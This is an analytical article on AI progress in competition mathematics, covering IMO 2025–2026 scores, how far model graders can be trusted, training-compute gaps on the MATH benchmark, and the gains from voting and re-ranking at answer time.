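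Epoch AI also read the solutions and found mostly routine reasoning. Problem 3 is about functions *f* for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all positive integers *a* and *b*. The obvious first step is to set *b* equal to *a*. The second term is then *f*(*a*)^*f*(*a*), which *f*(*a*) divides, so *f*(*a*) must also divide *a*^*a*. Trying prime numbers next leads to most of the rest of the solution, and both systems did this.

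Problem 1 was easier for people but more revealing about models. It concerns a triangular array of points with *n* points along each side, which *n* lines must cover. The task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. There is a short way to simplify it:

- The boundary of the array contains 3*n* − 3 points.
- A line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary in at most two points, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* of them.
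- When *n* is 4 or more, 2*n* is less than 3*n* − 3, so at least one line must run along a side.
- Removing that line leaves the same problem with *n* − 1, and repeating this reduces every case to *n* = 3.

The systems proved the reduction with paragraphs of algebra, while people tend to see it in a picture. Epoch AI attributes the systems' approach to a lack of spatial intuition.

Problem 6 is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is 2,112, though a natural guess is 4,048. Epoch AI infers that no language model found the correct answer.

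The argument is convincing about difficulty, but Chen's ratings are a poor guide to what models find hard. Both experimental systems solved problem 1, which Chen rates the easiest of the six, but none of the public models that MathArena tested could. Epoch AI suspects the public models only needed more time to find the algebraic route. Still, going from about 13 points to 35 was a large improvement. Epoch AI describes it as an improvement in reliability, since each system had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a gap. That is enough for dating when AI systems passed a medal cutoff, because students also win medals by being reliable on problems of medium difficulty.

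### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores within a week of the 2026 exam. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported on 22 July that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), had scored 42. Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia.

Developers received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to submit their proofs within a set time, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the proofs.

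According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), Xiaohongshu achieved the perfect score with a separate branch of the model it later released. The company ran this branch inside a custom *harness*, software that controls how a model works through a task. In this harness, the model repeatedly wrote proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The score of 42 therefore shows that the whole system passed the cutoff, and nobody has shown that the downloadable model could match it alone.

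Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 42 with a much simpler setup. The *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July, reports that Anthropic gave the model each problem without tools or a harness, asked for a rigorous proof, and collected four solutions per problem. Three language models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then graded the first solution to each problem and gave all six full marks.

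Anthropic had decided in advance which six proofs the experts would see, so it couldn't pick the best ones. One of the 24 solutions came from a rerun at a lower effort setting, after the original attempt reached the output limit. The experts' marks support the score of 42 well, but they are weaker evidence about the other 18 proofs. If only 61% of the proofs the panel approved were correct, the experts would still have found all six of theirs correct about 5% of the time.

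Other people ran the leading models themselves. Deedy Das, an investor, reported on LinkedIn that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a system from the startup Axiom Math, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had all scored 42. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reported scores of 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5 and 35 for Kimi K3. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, so these totals are higher than a typical single attempt would earn.

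| System | Score in 2026 | Who or what checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, in a custom harness | 42 | IMO graders |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO graders |
| Nvidia's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three language models, plus human experts on six proofs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Cline's test | 42 | Language models |
| Claude Fable 5, in Cline's test | 41 | Language models |
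| Kimi K3, in Cline's test | 35 | Language models |

### How far model judges can be trusted

Nvidia's entry is the best evidence on how grading by language models compares with official grading, because models and IMO graders marked the same proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs and uses a panel of models to decide when one is ready to submit. A separate panel of models also graded the proofs. The official graders gave full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 but only one point each on problems 3 and 6, whose proofs both panels had credited.

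The official total was 30, one point above the gold cutoff. The model judges were wrong only on problems 3 and 6, the two hard ones, where full marks would have raised the total to 42. The system kept searching after the deadline and found another proof of problem 6, which an independent human grader unofficially gave 4 out of 7.

This makes Cline's cheaper gold medals doubtful. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly small model that anyone can download, scored 30 in Cline's test. It earned 21 points for three complete solutions, and model judges gave it the other nine as partial credit on problems 2, 3 and 6. If official graders had given one point for each of those three problems, as they did for Nemotron's two failed proofs, it would have scored 24, enough for silver. With no partial credit, it would have scored 21, enough for bronze.

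*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a proof gets 7 only if it is complete and 0 if any essential step is missing. A leading model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each solution, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a harness for long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's average was two points lower in OpenAI's agent than in AutoFyn, so it was not perfect in OpenAI's agent.

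The harness made a much larger difference to a weaker model. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, moving from bronze to gold. A claim that a model has passed a medal cutoff is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

Formal proofs avoid the problem of judges. In October 2026, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that a group of agents based on GPT-5.6 had solved all six problems, which Axiom Math had translated into formal language. The conditions were different again, because the translation was done in advance and there was no exam clock, but an error in a hard proof is unlikely to go unnoticed when the proof is formal.

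IMO graders, human experts working for Anthropic, past medallists and formal checking all support complete solutions to the 2026 IMO paper by one AI system or another. This agreement matters more than any single score. It firmly establishes that AI has reached a perfect score of 42, although some of the individual reports of that score are not firmly established.

### Epoch AI's argument after the 2026 contest

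The 2026 IMO had more of the hard problems Epoch AI had wanted. Cline gives the median student score as 7 on problems 1 and 4, 2 on problem 5, 1 on problem 2, and 0 on problems 3 and 6. Only two of the six members of the strong American team fully solved problem 3, and according to the British Mathematical Olympiad, one member of the British team did. Student scores measure difficulty imperfectly, but a perfect score clearly required more than solving five easy-to-medium problems.

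The exam also separated AI systems from one another. In the AutoFyn tests, the models below the top two failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs in the two agent harnesses. Official graders gave Nemotron one point on it. The year before, the best systems had all scored 35 and were far from solving the next problem.

These results support Epoch AI's reading of 2025, but its pessimism about the IMO as a test now seems specific to that year. The 2025 exam had no suitable problem to show how close AI systems were to solving hard olympiad problems, and by July 2026 they could solve them. Part of the improvement came well before the 2026 contest. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think had scored up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level proof problems, when given more computing time. AI systems may therefore have been capable of a perfect IMO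 score some months before the contest.

The 2026 contest has the opposite limitation: several systems reached the maximum, so their scores can't show which is strongest.

### Silver before the AIME median

In the summer of 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the IMO silver cutoff, about seven weeks before o1-preview and o1-mini passed the median AIME student. GPT-4o was then solving only about one AIME problem in eight. No student wins an IMO medal with AIME results that weak, since students reach the IMO through exams like the AIME.

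On a single timeline, AI reached IMO silver seven weeks before the AIME median because the timeline combines different kinds of systems. AlphaProof had trained for formal proof and could search for days, with Lean checking every step, while GPT-4o was a general chatbot that wrote one answer in ordinary language. The seven-week gap is therefore useless as a measure of how fast AI moved through the human range.

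If we count only general language models, AI passed the thresholds in the expected order: the AIME median in September 2024, the top 1% of AIME students in January 2025, and the IMO bronze, silver and gold cutoffs together in July 2025. IMO gold came ten months after the AIME median, and a perfect score came twelve months after that. OpenAI's model is better evidence for the July 2025 date than Google's, which had special preparation.

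The dates also change if only publicly released models count. In July 2025, no public model that MathArena tested reached the bronze cutoff. In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it said performed at gold level on the 2025 problems, which were then four months old. On problems that were certainly new, public models went from below bronze at the 2025 contest to a perfect score at the next one.

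## Measuring the gap in training compute

The best models went from 40% on MATH, the PhD student's score, to 90%, the medallist's, with perhaps ten times more training compute, or less. The increase was this small because developers kept finding better methods. A developer who could only enlarge one kind of model, without changing its methods, would probably have needed between a thousand and ten thousand times more compute. Either figure could be called the "compute gap" between the PhD student and the medallist, so anyone who quotes one needs to specify which they mean.

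### Estimating one model's compute

Training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* floating-point operations (FLOP), where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

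*Mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* includes only those. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, but Epoch AI counts only the 21 billion that are active.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the formula and 9.8 × 10²⁴ with the hardware method, and settled on 7.9 × 10²⁴. The two results differ by 0.2 orders of magnitude, which is small for this purpose.

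Some developers publish too little for either method to work. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute from a press report that training had cost less than €20 million. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

To get the gap between two models, take the base-10 logarithm of each figure and subtract.

### What the record-setting models used

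Minerva's compute includes PaLM's original training, which took 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 780 billion tokens. Lewkowycz and colleagues then gave the model mathematical training on another 26 billion tokens, which added about 0.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | MATH score | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5.2% | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.50 | Calculated from disclosed size and data |
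| Minerva 540B | 33.6%, or 50.3% with voting | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 24.42 | Calculated from disclosed size and data |
| GPT-4 | 47.7% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 | Estimated |
| Specialised Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.1% with many attempts | Unknown | | |
| o1 | 94.8% | Unknown | | |

The gap in training compute between GPT-3 and Minerva is 0.9 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 is only a starting point, since it passed none of the six human scores. In the MATH paper, it was outscored by a version of GPT-2 with less than a hundredth as many parameters, which reached 6.9% after extra training on mathematics exercises.

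From Minerva to GPT-4 the gap is also about 0.9, or anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2 given the uncertainty about GPT-4.

The gap from 40% to 90% is harder to measure, because neither of the first two models to score above 90% has a public compute estimate. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* names GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor and attributes o1's gains to a new kind of training that didn't require much more compute. GPT-4o's training compute is also unknown.

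Any figure for the training compute of the specialised Gemini or o1 is therefore a guess. Suppose each used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4 and the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta disclosed for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. With many attempts per problem, the gap from Minerva to the specialised Gemini is then 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude. With one attempt, the gap from GPT-4 to o1 is between −0.3 and 0.7 orders of magnitude. A negative gap would mean that o1 passed the medallist's score with less training compute than GPT-4 used to pass the student's.

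### What one method would have needed

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained Minerva in three sizes, so its scores show how accuracy changes when a model gets larger and little else changes. Accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever, because it can't exceed 100%. Researchers therefore commonly convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper limit. On this scale, the distance from 80% to 90% is twice the distance from 40% to 50%.

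| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm | Accuracy, one attempt | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 4.6 × 10²² | 22.66 | 14.1% | −1.81 |
| Minerva 62B | 3.3 × 10²³ | 23.52 | 27.6% | −0.96 |
| Minerva 540B | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 24.42 | 33.6% | −0.68 |

The rest takes three steps.

1. Fit a straight line to the log-odds and the logarithms of compute. By least squares, the slope is 0.64 per order of magnitude.
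2. Find the distance between the two human scores. The log-odds of 40% are −0.41 and those of 90% are 2.20, so the distance is 2.60.
3. Divide 2.60 by 0.64, which gives 4.1 orders of magnitude.

Majority voting raises all three accuracies, to 25.4%, 43.4% and 50.3%, but hardly changes the slope. The answer becomes 4.2.

If the single-attempt line continued to hold, a larger Minerva would reach 40% at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and 90% at about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The compute for 90% is nearly 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-4.

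Three points are very few for an extrapolation this long. The slope between the two smaller models alone gives a width of 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the slope between the two larger ones gives 8.2. The models also differed in how much training they received. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest one "highly undertrained" because it was trained on 26 billion tokens in the mathematical stage, compared with 164 billion for the smallest. With equal training it would probably have scored higher, which would make the slope steeper and the width smaller.

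PaLM provides another comparison because its three models were all trained on the same 780 billion tokens. They scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% on MATH before the extra mathematical training. These scores give a slope of 1.0 and a width of 2.6 orders of magnitude, but all three are far below the range of interest.

### The same fit with Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen models are better suited to this exercise because they come in more sizes and their scores reach higher. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives MATH scores for two generations of base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Alibaba tested them all in the same way. The older generation trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the newer one on about 36 trillion. The compute figures below come from the formula and assume that models of every size trained on all of their generation's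 tokens.

| Qwen2.5 size | Compute (FLOP) | MATH | Qwen3 size | Compute (FLOP) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5.4 × 10²² | 19.5% | 0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 32.4% |
| 1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 35.0% | 1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 43.5% |
| 3B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 42.6% | 4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 54.1% |
| 7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 49.8% | 8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 60.8% |
| 14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 55.6% | 14B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 62.0% |
| 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 57.7% | 32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 61.6% |
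| 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 62.1% | | | |

For Qwen2.5, the slope is 0.84 per order of magnitude of training compute, and the width from 40% to 90% is 3.1 orders of magnitude. For Qwen3, the slope is 0.75 and the width is 3.5. Both widths are somewhat below Minerva's 4.1, which is consistent with the largest Minerva model being undertrained.

These widths may still be too small, because the scores level off even in log-odds. A line through only the four largest Qwen2.5 models gives 5.6 orders of magnitude. The three largest dense Qwen3 models score almost the same, so a line through those would not reach 90% at any realistic size. Something other than size, such as how well they follow the test's format, may be limiting the base models. A reasonable summary is three to four orders of magnitude, with more uncertainty above that range than below it.

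The table also shows why it is better to compare compute than parameters. Comparing parameters can exaggerate improvements in method. Alibaba points out that Qwen3 models match Qwen2.5 models about twice their size, but Qwen3 also trained on twice as many tokens. The 32B Qwen3 and the 72B Qwen2.5 used about the same compute and scored within a point of each other. In the middle of the range, though, Qwen3 scores four or five points higher at equal compute.

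### Why the two gaps differ

If a single method needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute, and the record-setting models used at most about 10 times more, then better methods raised effective compute by a factor of roughly 100 to 10,000. The estimate is rough because the record-setting models' compute is partly a guess, and because o1 also spent far more compute on each answer.

Minerva shows how a change of method can replace scale. The largest PaLM model scored 8.8%. The mathematical training that turned it into Minerva raised its score to 33.6% and added 3% to its total compute. The trend across PaLM's three sizes implies that reaching that score through scale alone would have taken about 40 times more compute. The smallest Minerva scored 14.1%, also beating the largest PaLM, with 1/55 of the compute.

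Similar differences appear between general models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and some people doubted the figure because the model seemed too good for so little compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* replies that Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did significantly worse because it lacked many of DeepSeek-V3's design improvements.

### The projection of 10³⁵ parameters

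Hendrycks and colleagues also made a fixed-method estimate. They projected that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, assuming that accuracy would keep rising by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in model size.

Extending a line through the results for the MATH paper's smallest and largest GPT-2 models reproduces its estimate that 40% accuracy would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵.

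Fitting a straight line is part of the problem, because a given improvement adds few points near the bottom of the scoring scale but can add many more in the middle. Repeating the calculation in log-odds gives about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude lower but still about 60 million times the size of GPT-3.

The most important assumption was that the method would stay the same. The GPT-2 models gave their answers directly. When Hendrycks and colleagues had the largest one write out a solution first, its accuracy fell to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. Minerva also wrote out its solutions, but it had been trained on far more mathematics, and its 62-billion-parameter version passed 40% with majority voting.

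The MATH paper already gave evidence that training data could matter more than model size. A 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on a large set of mathematics exercises scored 5.4%, while a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, 130 times as many, scored 5.2% without that training.

The compute gap estimated from Minerva is also somewhat suspect, because it uses models that span 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute and extends their trend more than four orders of magnitude beyond the largest. The GPT-2 projection is far worse, since it extrapolated a trend covering 1.2 orders of magnitude across 26. Neither line is a forecast of how much compute a future model will need.

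### Scores and compute across many developers

Another approach is to plot accuracy against training compute for every model whose compute is known or estimated, regardless of developer. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that accuracy on level 5 of MATH rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. At that rate, going from 40% to 90% takes 2.9 orders of magnitude more compute. Near the middle of the scale, 17 points is about 0.7 in log-odds, and if the slope is constant in log-odds instead, the same gain takes 3.8 orders of magnitude.

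Both numbers are close to the fixed-method widths, but the agreement may be partly luck. The models differ in age, data and design, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The trend also covers only level 5 problems, unlike the human scores.

Denain describes the trend as noisy. Three models in Epoch AI's data, each trained with about 7.8 or 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, show how noisy it is.

| Model | Release | Level 5 accuracy |
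|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 58% |

Within five months, accuracy at the same compute rose by 36 points, as much as the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. Some of this gain may come from differences in test settings. The trend is therefore a poor way to infer a model's compute from its score.

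### Small models that pass the old scores

Some recent small models exceed the human scores with about as much pretraining compute as GPT-3, which solved one problem in twenty. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports a score of 75.8% for a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters, just above the best of the four students without a contest record. The general Qwen2.5 model of that size took about half of GPT-3's compute, not counting any specialised training.

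Qwen3-1.7B's pretraining took about 1.2 times GPT-3's compute, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than Minerva used to reach 50.3% with voting. Its base model scored 43.5%, around the PhD student's level. Alibaba reports that the model scored 93.4% on the 500-problem subset of MATH after the later stages of training. Those stages raised its score across nearly the whole range between the student and the medallist without making the model any bigger.

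*From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports a less favourable outside test, in which the same model scored 84.1% on the subset, below the medallist's 90%. On the 2025 AIME it scored 34.6%, or 5.2 out of 15, a little below that year's median student. Specialised models can be much more uneven. In the same tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math assistant scored 72.0% on the MATH subset but 9.2% on the 2025 AIME, so its MATH score is a poor predictor of how it would do on a new contest.

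A small model's training compute also excludes the compute used to train the models whose output it was trained on. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. This took a tenth of the GPU time of putting each small model through the full process. Earlier Qwen models also generated trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training text, including textbooks and worked questions.

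An estimate of the compute needed to copy an existing ability can leave out the teacher models, but an estimate of the compute the field needed to reach that ability for the first time has to include them. Training Qwen2.5-72B alone, which Alibaba used to filter practice problems for the largest Qwen3 models, took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 21 times as much as pretraining Qwen3-1.7B.

### One standard deviation per order of magnitude

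Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations on the human scale, with "huge error bars". He expected the same increase to also allow three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast.

The estimate draws on two comparisons between OpenAI models. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and beat it by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on a set of standardised exams. On the AIME and on Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the one before. Greenblatt treats each step as about a tenfold increase in compute.

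Other evidence suggests larger gains. During one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero improved from the level of about the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best with slightly less than three times the compute, or about four standard deviations per order of magnitude. A comparison of human brain size with IQ gives two to six standard deviations. Greenblatt puts more weight on the evidence from language models.

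The AIME part can be checked against student scores. No full distribution is available for 2024, so the ranks below are based on the 2010 and 2023 distributions and on the rough estimate that a tenth of AMC entrants reach the AIME. Converting the ranks to standard deviations assumes, as Greenblatt does, that ability is normally distributed.

| Model | Score on the 2024 AIME | Rank among AIME students | Standard deviations above average | Rank among AMC entrants | Standard deviations above average |
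|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.7 | Top 25% | 0.67 | Top 2.5% | 1.96 |
| o1 | 11.1 | Top 5% | 1.64 | Top 0.5% | 2.58 |
| o3 | 14.5 | Top 1% or better | At least 2.33 | Top 0.1% or better | At least 3.09 |

Among AIME students, the improvement from o1-preview to o1 is 0.97 standard deviations, very close to Greenblatt's figure. If o1-preview's score of 6.7 only reached the top 35% in 2024, when the median was 5, the improvement is 1.3 standard deviations. The improvement from o1 to o3 is at least 0.7, but o3 scores too close to the maximum for the exam to show how much larger it is.

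The same step from o1-preview to o1, with the same scores, is only 0.62 standard deviations when the comparison group is all AMC entrants. A gap in standard deviations is therefore meaningful only if the population is named. Greenblatt acknowledges mixing figures for the general population with figures for particular fields.

Scores on the newer exams weaken the case for the second step. On the 2025 AIME, o1 averaged 12.3 out of 15, just below the 12.7 that marks the top 1% of students. The released version of o3 averaged 13.4. To be a full standard deviation above o1, o3 would have needed a score that only about one AIME student in 1,500 reaches, and 13.4 is very unlikely to be that rare if 12.7 is already in the top 1%. The two tests used different reasoning settings, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

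The compute figures are the weaker part of the estimate. Greenblatt's tenfold increase between o1-preview and o1 is a guess. OpenAI announced a tenfold increase between o1 and o3, but The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that this applied to reasoning training, which is only one stage of training. Greenblatt's estimate is best read as the effect of ten times more reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, and it can't be applied to total training compute.

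### The missing reinforcement-learning compute

Reasoning models go through pretraining and then a second stage that Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calls reasoning training. In this stage, the model attempts difficult problems and learns from feedback on its solutions, a process known as reinforcement learning. The formula 6 × *N* × *D* gives the pretraining compute from two numbers that many developers publish. To estimate the compute used for reasoning training, an outsider would also need to know how many problems the model practised on, how many attempts it made at each and how long those attempts were.

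During reinforcement learning, the largest Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps on 3,995 problems. Alibaba describes the number of attempts per problem only as "high", so the total number of attempts can't be calculated from these figures.

Ratios are not much use without a starting amount. Suppose that o1 and o3 had the same pretraining and that o3 had ten times as much reasoning training, as OpenAI said. The growth in total training compute then depends on how large the reasoning stage was for o1:

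- If it was 1% of pretraining, the total grew by 0.04 orders of magnitude.
- If it was 10%, the total grew by 0.26.
- If it was as large as pretraining, the total grew by 0.74.

The same announcement is therefore compatible with almost no growth in total compute and with a more than fivefold increase.

Knowing the GPU time would help less in estimating compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating attempts. Even if the number of GPU-hours were known, the reinforcement-learning compute would still be uncertain by a factor of four.

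For reasoning models, a published pretraining figure is only a lower bound on training compute, and OpenAI's reasoning models have no published figure. Of the models that were first to pass a MATH marker with a single attempt, GPT-4 (March 2023) is the most recent with a usable compute estimate.

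## Counting the compute spent on answering

A trained model's score can vary with the amount of compute it uses to answer. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 with one attempt per problem. Without further training, it averaged 12.5 with a majority vote over 64 attempts and 13.9 when a scoring model chose among 1,000.

### Three ranks from one model

The ranks below again come from the MAA's counts for 2010 and Pengi AI's figures for 2023.

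| Method | Score | Rank in 2010 | Rank in 2023 | Rough percentile among qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 11.1 | Top 6% | Top 2.5% | 95th |
| Vote over 64 attempts | 12.5 | Between the top 3% and the top 1.5% | Between the top 2.5% and the top 1% | 98th |
| Best of 1,000, chosen by a scoring model | 13.9 | Just outside the top 0.4% (AIME I only) | Top 1% or better | Above the 99th |

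The cutoff for the top 1% was 13 in both years, so o1 passed it only with the scoring model. The two 2024 AIME papers have 30 problems between them, and o1's scores correspond to about 22, 25 and 28 correct answers. The rise from the 95th percentile to above the 99th therefore came from about six more correct answers.

OpenAI wrote that a score of 13.9 "places it among the top 500 students nationally". If anything, this understates the result. In 2010 only about 100 students scored 13 or more, and 405 scored 11 or more, so even the single-attempt score would probably have placed in the top 500.

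The company also said that 13.9 was above the cutoff for the USAMO, which is harder to check because qualification also depends on the AMC 12. Areteem gives the 2024 cutoff as 245 for students who took the AMC 12A and the AIME I. With 13.9 on the AIME, o1 would have needed 106 on the AMC 12A. With 12.5 it would have needed 120, and with 11.1 it would have needed 134, close to the top 1% threshold for the AMC 12A the following season. The cutoff was 220 for students who took the AIME II instead, which lowers all three requirements by 25 points. The claim is plausible for 13.9, but OpenAI published no AMC score for o1.

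### Longer reasoning, voting and re-ranking

The simplest way to spend more compute is to let the model write for longer before it answers, which gives it room for more tries and checks. OpenAI's chart shows o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME rising smoothly with the logarithm of the compute spent on each answer. The company measured the single-attempt score of 11.1 at the highest setting, so even that score required a lot of compute.

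With enough attempts, majority voting almost always returns the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, but a vote over many attempts almost never does. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, OpenAI reported that voting raised o1's overall score only from 77.3% to 78.0% and lowered its biology score from 69.2% to 68.4%. Wrong attempts are more likely to agree with each other when there are few options to choose from.

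Re-ranking replaces the vote with a judge:

1. Generate many solutions, in o1's case 1,000.
2. Have a separately trained scoring model rate each one.
3. Submit the answer that the ratings favour.

When a scoring model chooses among many attempts, the right answer doesn't have to be the most common, but it does have to appear and be ranked first. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 200, on average. It has a 27% chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. A vote would still fail if any wrong answer came up more often than the right one.

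### Accuracy per tenfold increase in samples

Going from 1 sample to 64 is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, and going from 1 to 1,000 is an increase of 3. Dividing each gain in accuracy by the corresponding number of orders of magnitude gives the average gain per tenfold increase in samples.

| Model and method | One attempt | Many attempts | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
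| GPT-4o, vote over 64 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 2.3 points | 0.23 |
| o1-preview, vote over 64 | 44.6% | 56.7% | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
| o1, vote over 64 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 0.30 |
| o1, re-ranking 1,000 | 74.4% | 93% | 6.2 points | 0.51 |

For o1, 4.9 percentage points is about three-quarters of a problem on a 15-problem paper. Voting helped the three models by similar amounts in log-odds. The gain looks largest for o1-preview mainly because its score was in the middle of the scale.

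Adding more votes would barely change these averages, because once there are enough to identify a model's most common answer to each problem, more votes don't change that answer.

In the Minerva results, voting over 64 attempts raised the largest model's MATH score by 0.69 in log-odds, while each tenfold increase in training compute added 0.64. By that rough estimate, using 64 times more inference compute raised the score as much as using about 12 times more training compute would have. Voting therefore takes little compute when a model only has to pass a marker once on a short exam, but a developer who expects to answer billions of questions may do better to train a stronger model.

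### Why proofs benefit less

Majority voting works on AIME answers because all correct answers to a problem are the same whole number. Two correct proofs may have no sentence in common, so the vote has to be on verdicts about a proof instead. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three cheap models on whether a proof deserves at least 6 points out of 7. It deliberately combines a model that tends to give too much credit with one that tends to give too little. This method can check a proof, but it can't combine many bad proofs into a good one.

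Longer reasoning helps with both kinds of problem, but on the AIME a model can also use the extra time to work out more small cases and guess the pattern. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI gave the public version of Deep Think ten attempts at the 2024 IMO problem about a snail and hidden monsters. Four attempts reached the correct answer, 3, by completely incorrect reasoning, and another four gave 2,022. If only answers counted, Deep Think would have scored 40%, and a vote would have tied between 3 and 2,022, but all ten attempts failed as proofs.

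Re-ranking depends on a judge that can tell a valid proof from one that is convincing but wrong. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tried to automate the marking of USAMO solutions and failed, even though the judging model had the marking scheme and a correct solution. Judges have improved since then, but they use a lot of compute. Nvidia's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, began each problem at the 2026 IMO with 384 attempts and had models judge each attempt 16 times, which took 6,144 judgments per problem. It accepted a proof only if the proof received full marks in all 16 judgments.

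In a later test on 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments to be favorable would have raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%. The risk of accepting an incorrect proof grows with the number of attempts, because the judge may err on each incorrect one. A judge that passes one incorrect proof in a thousand would pass at least one of 384 independent incorrect proofs about a third of the time.

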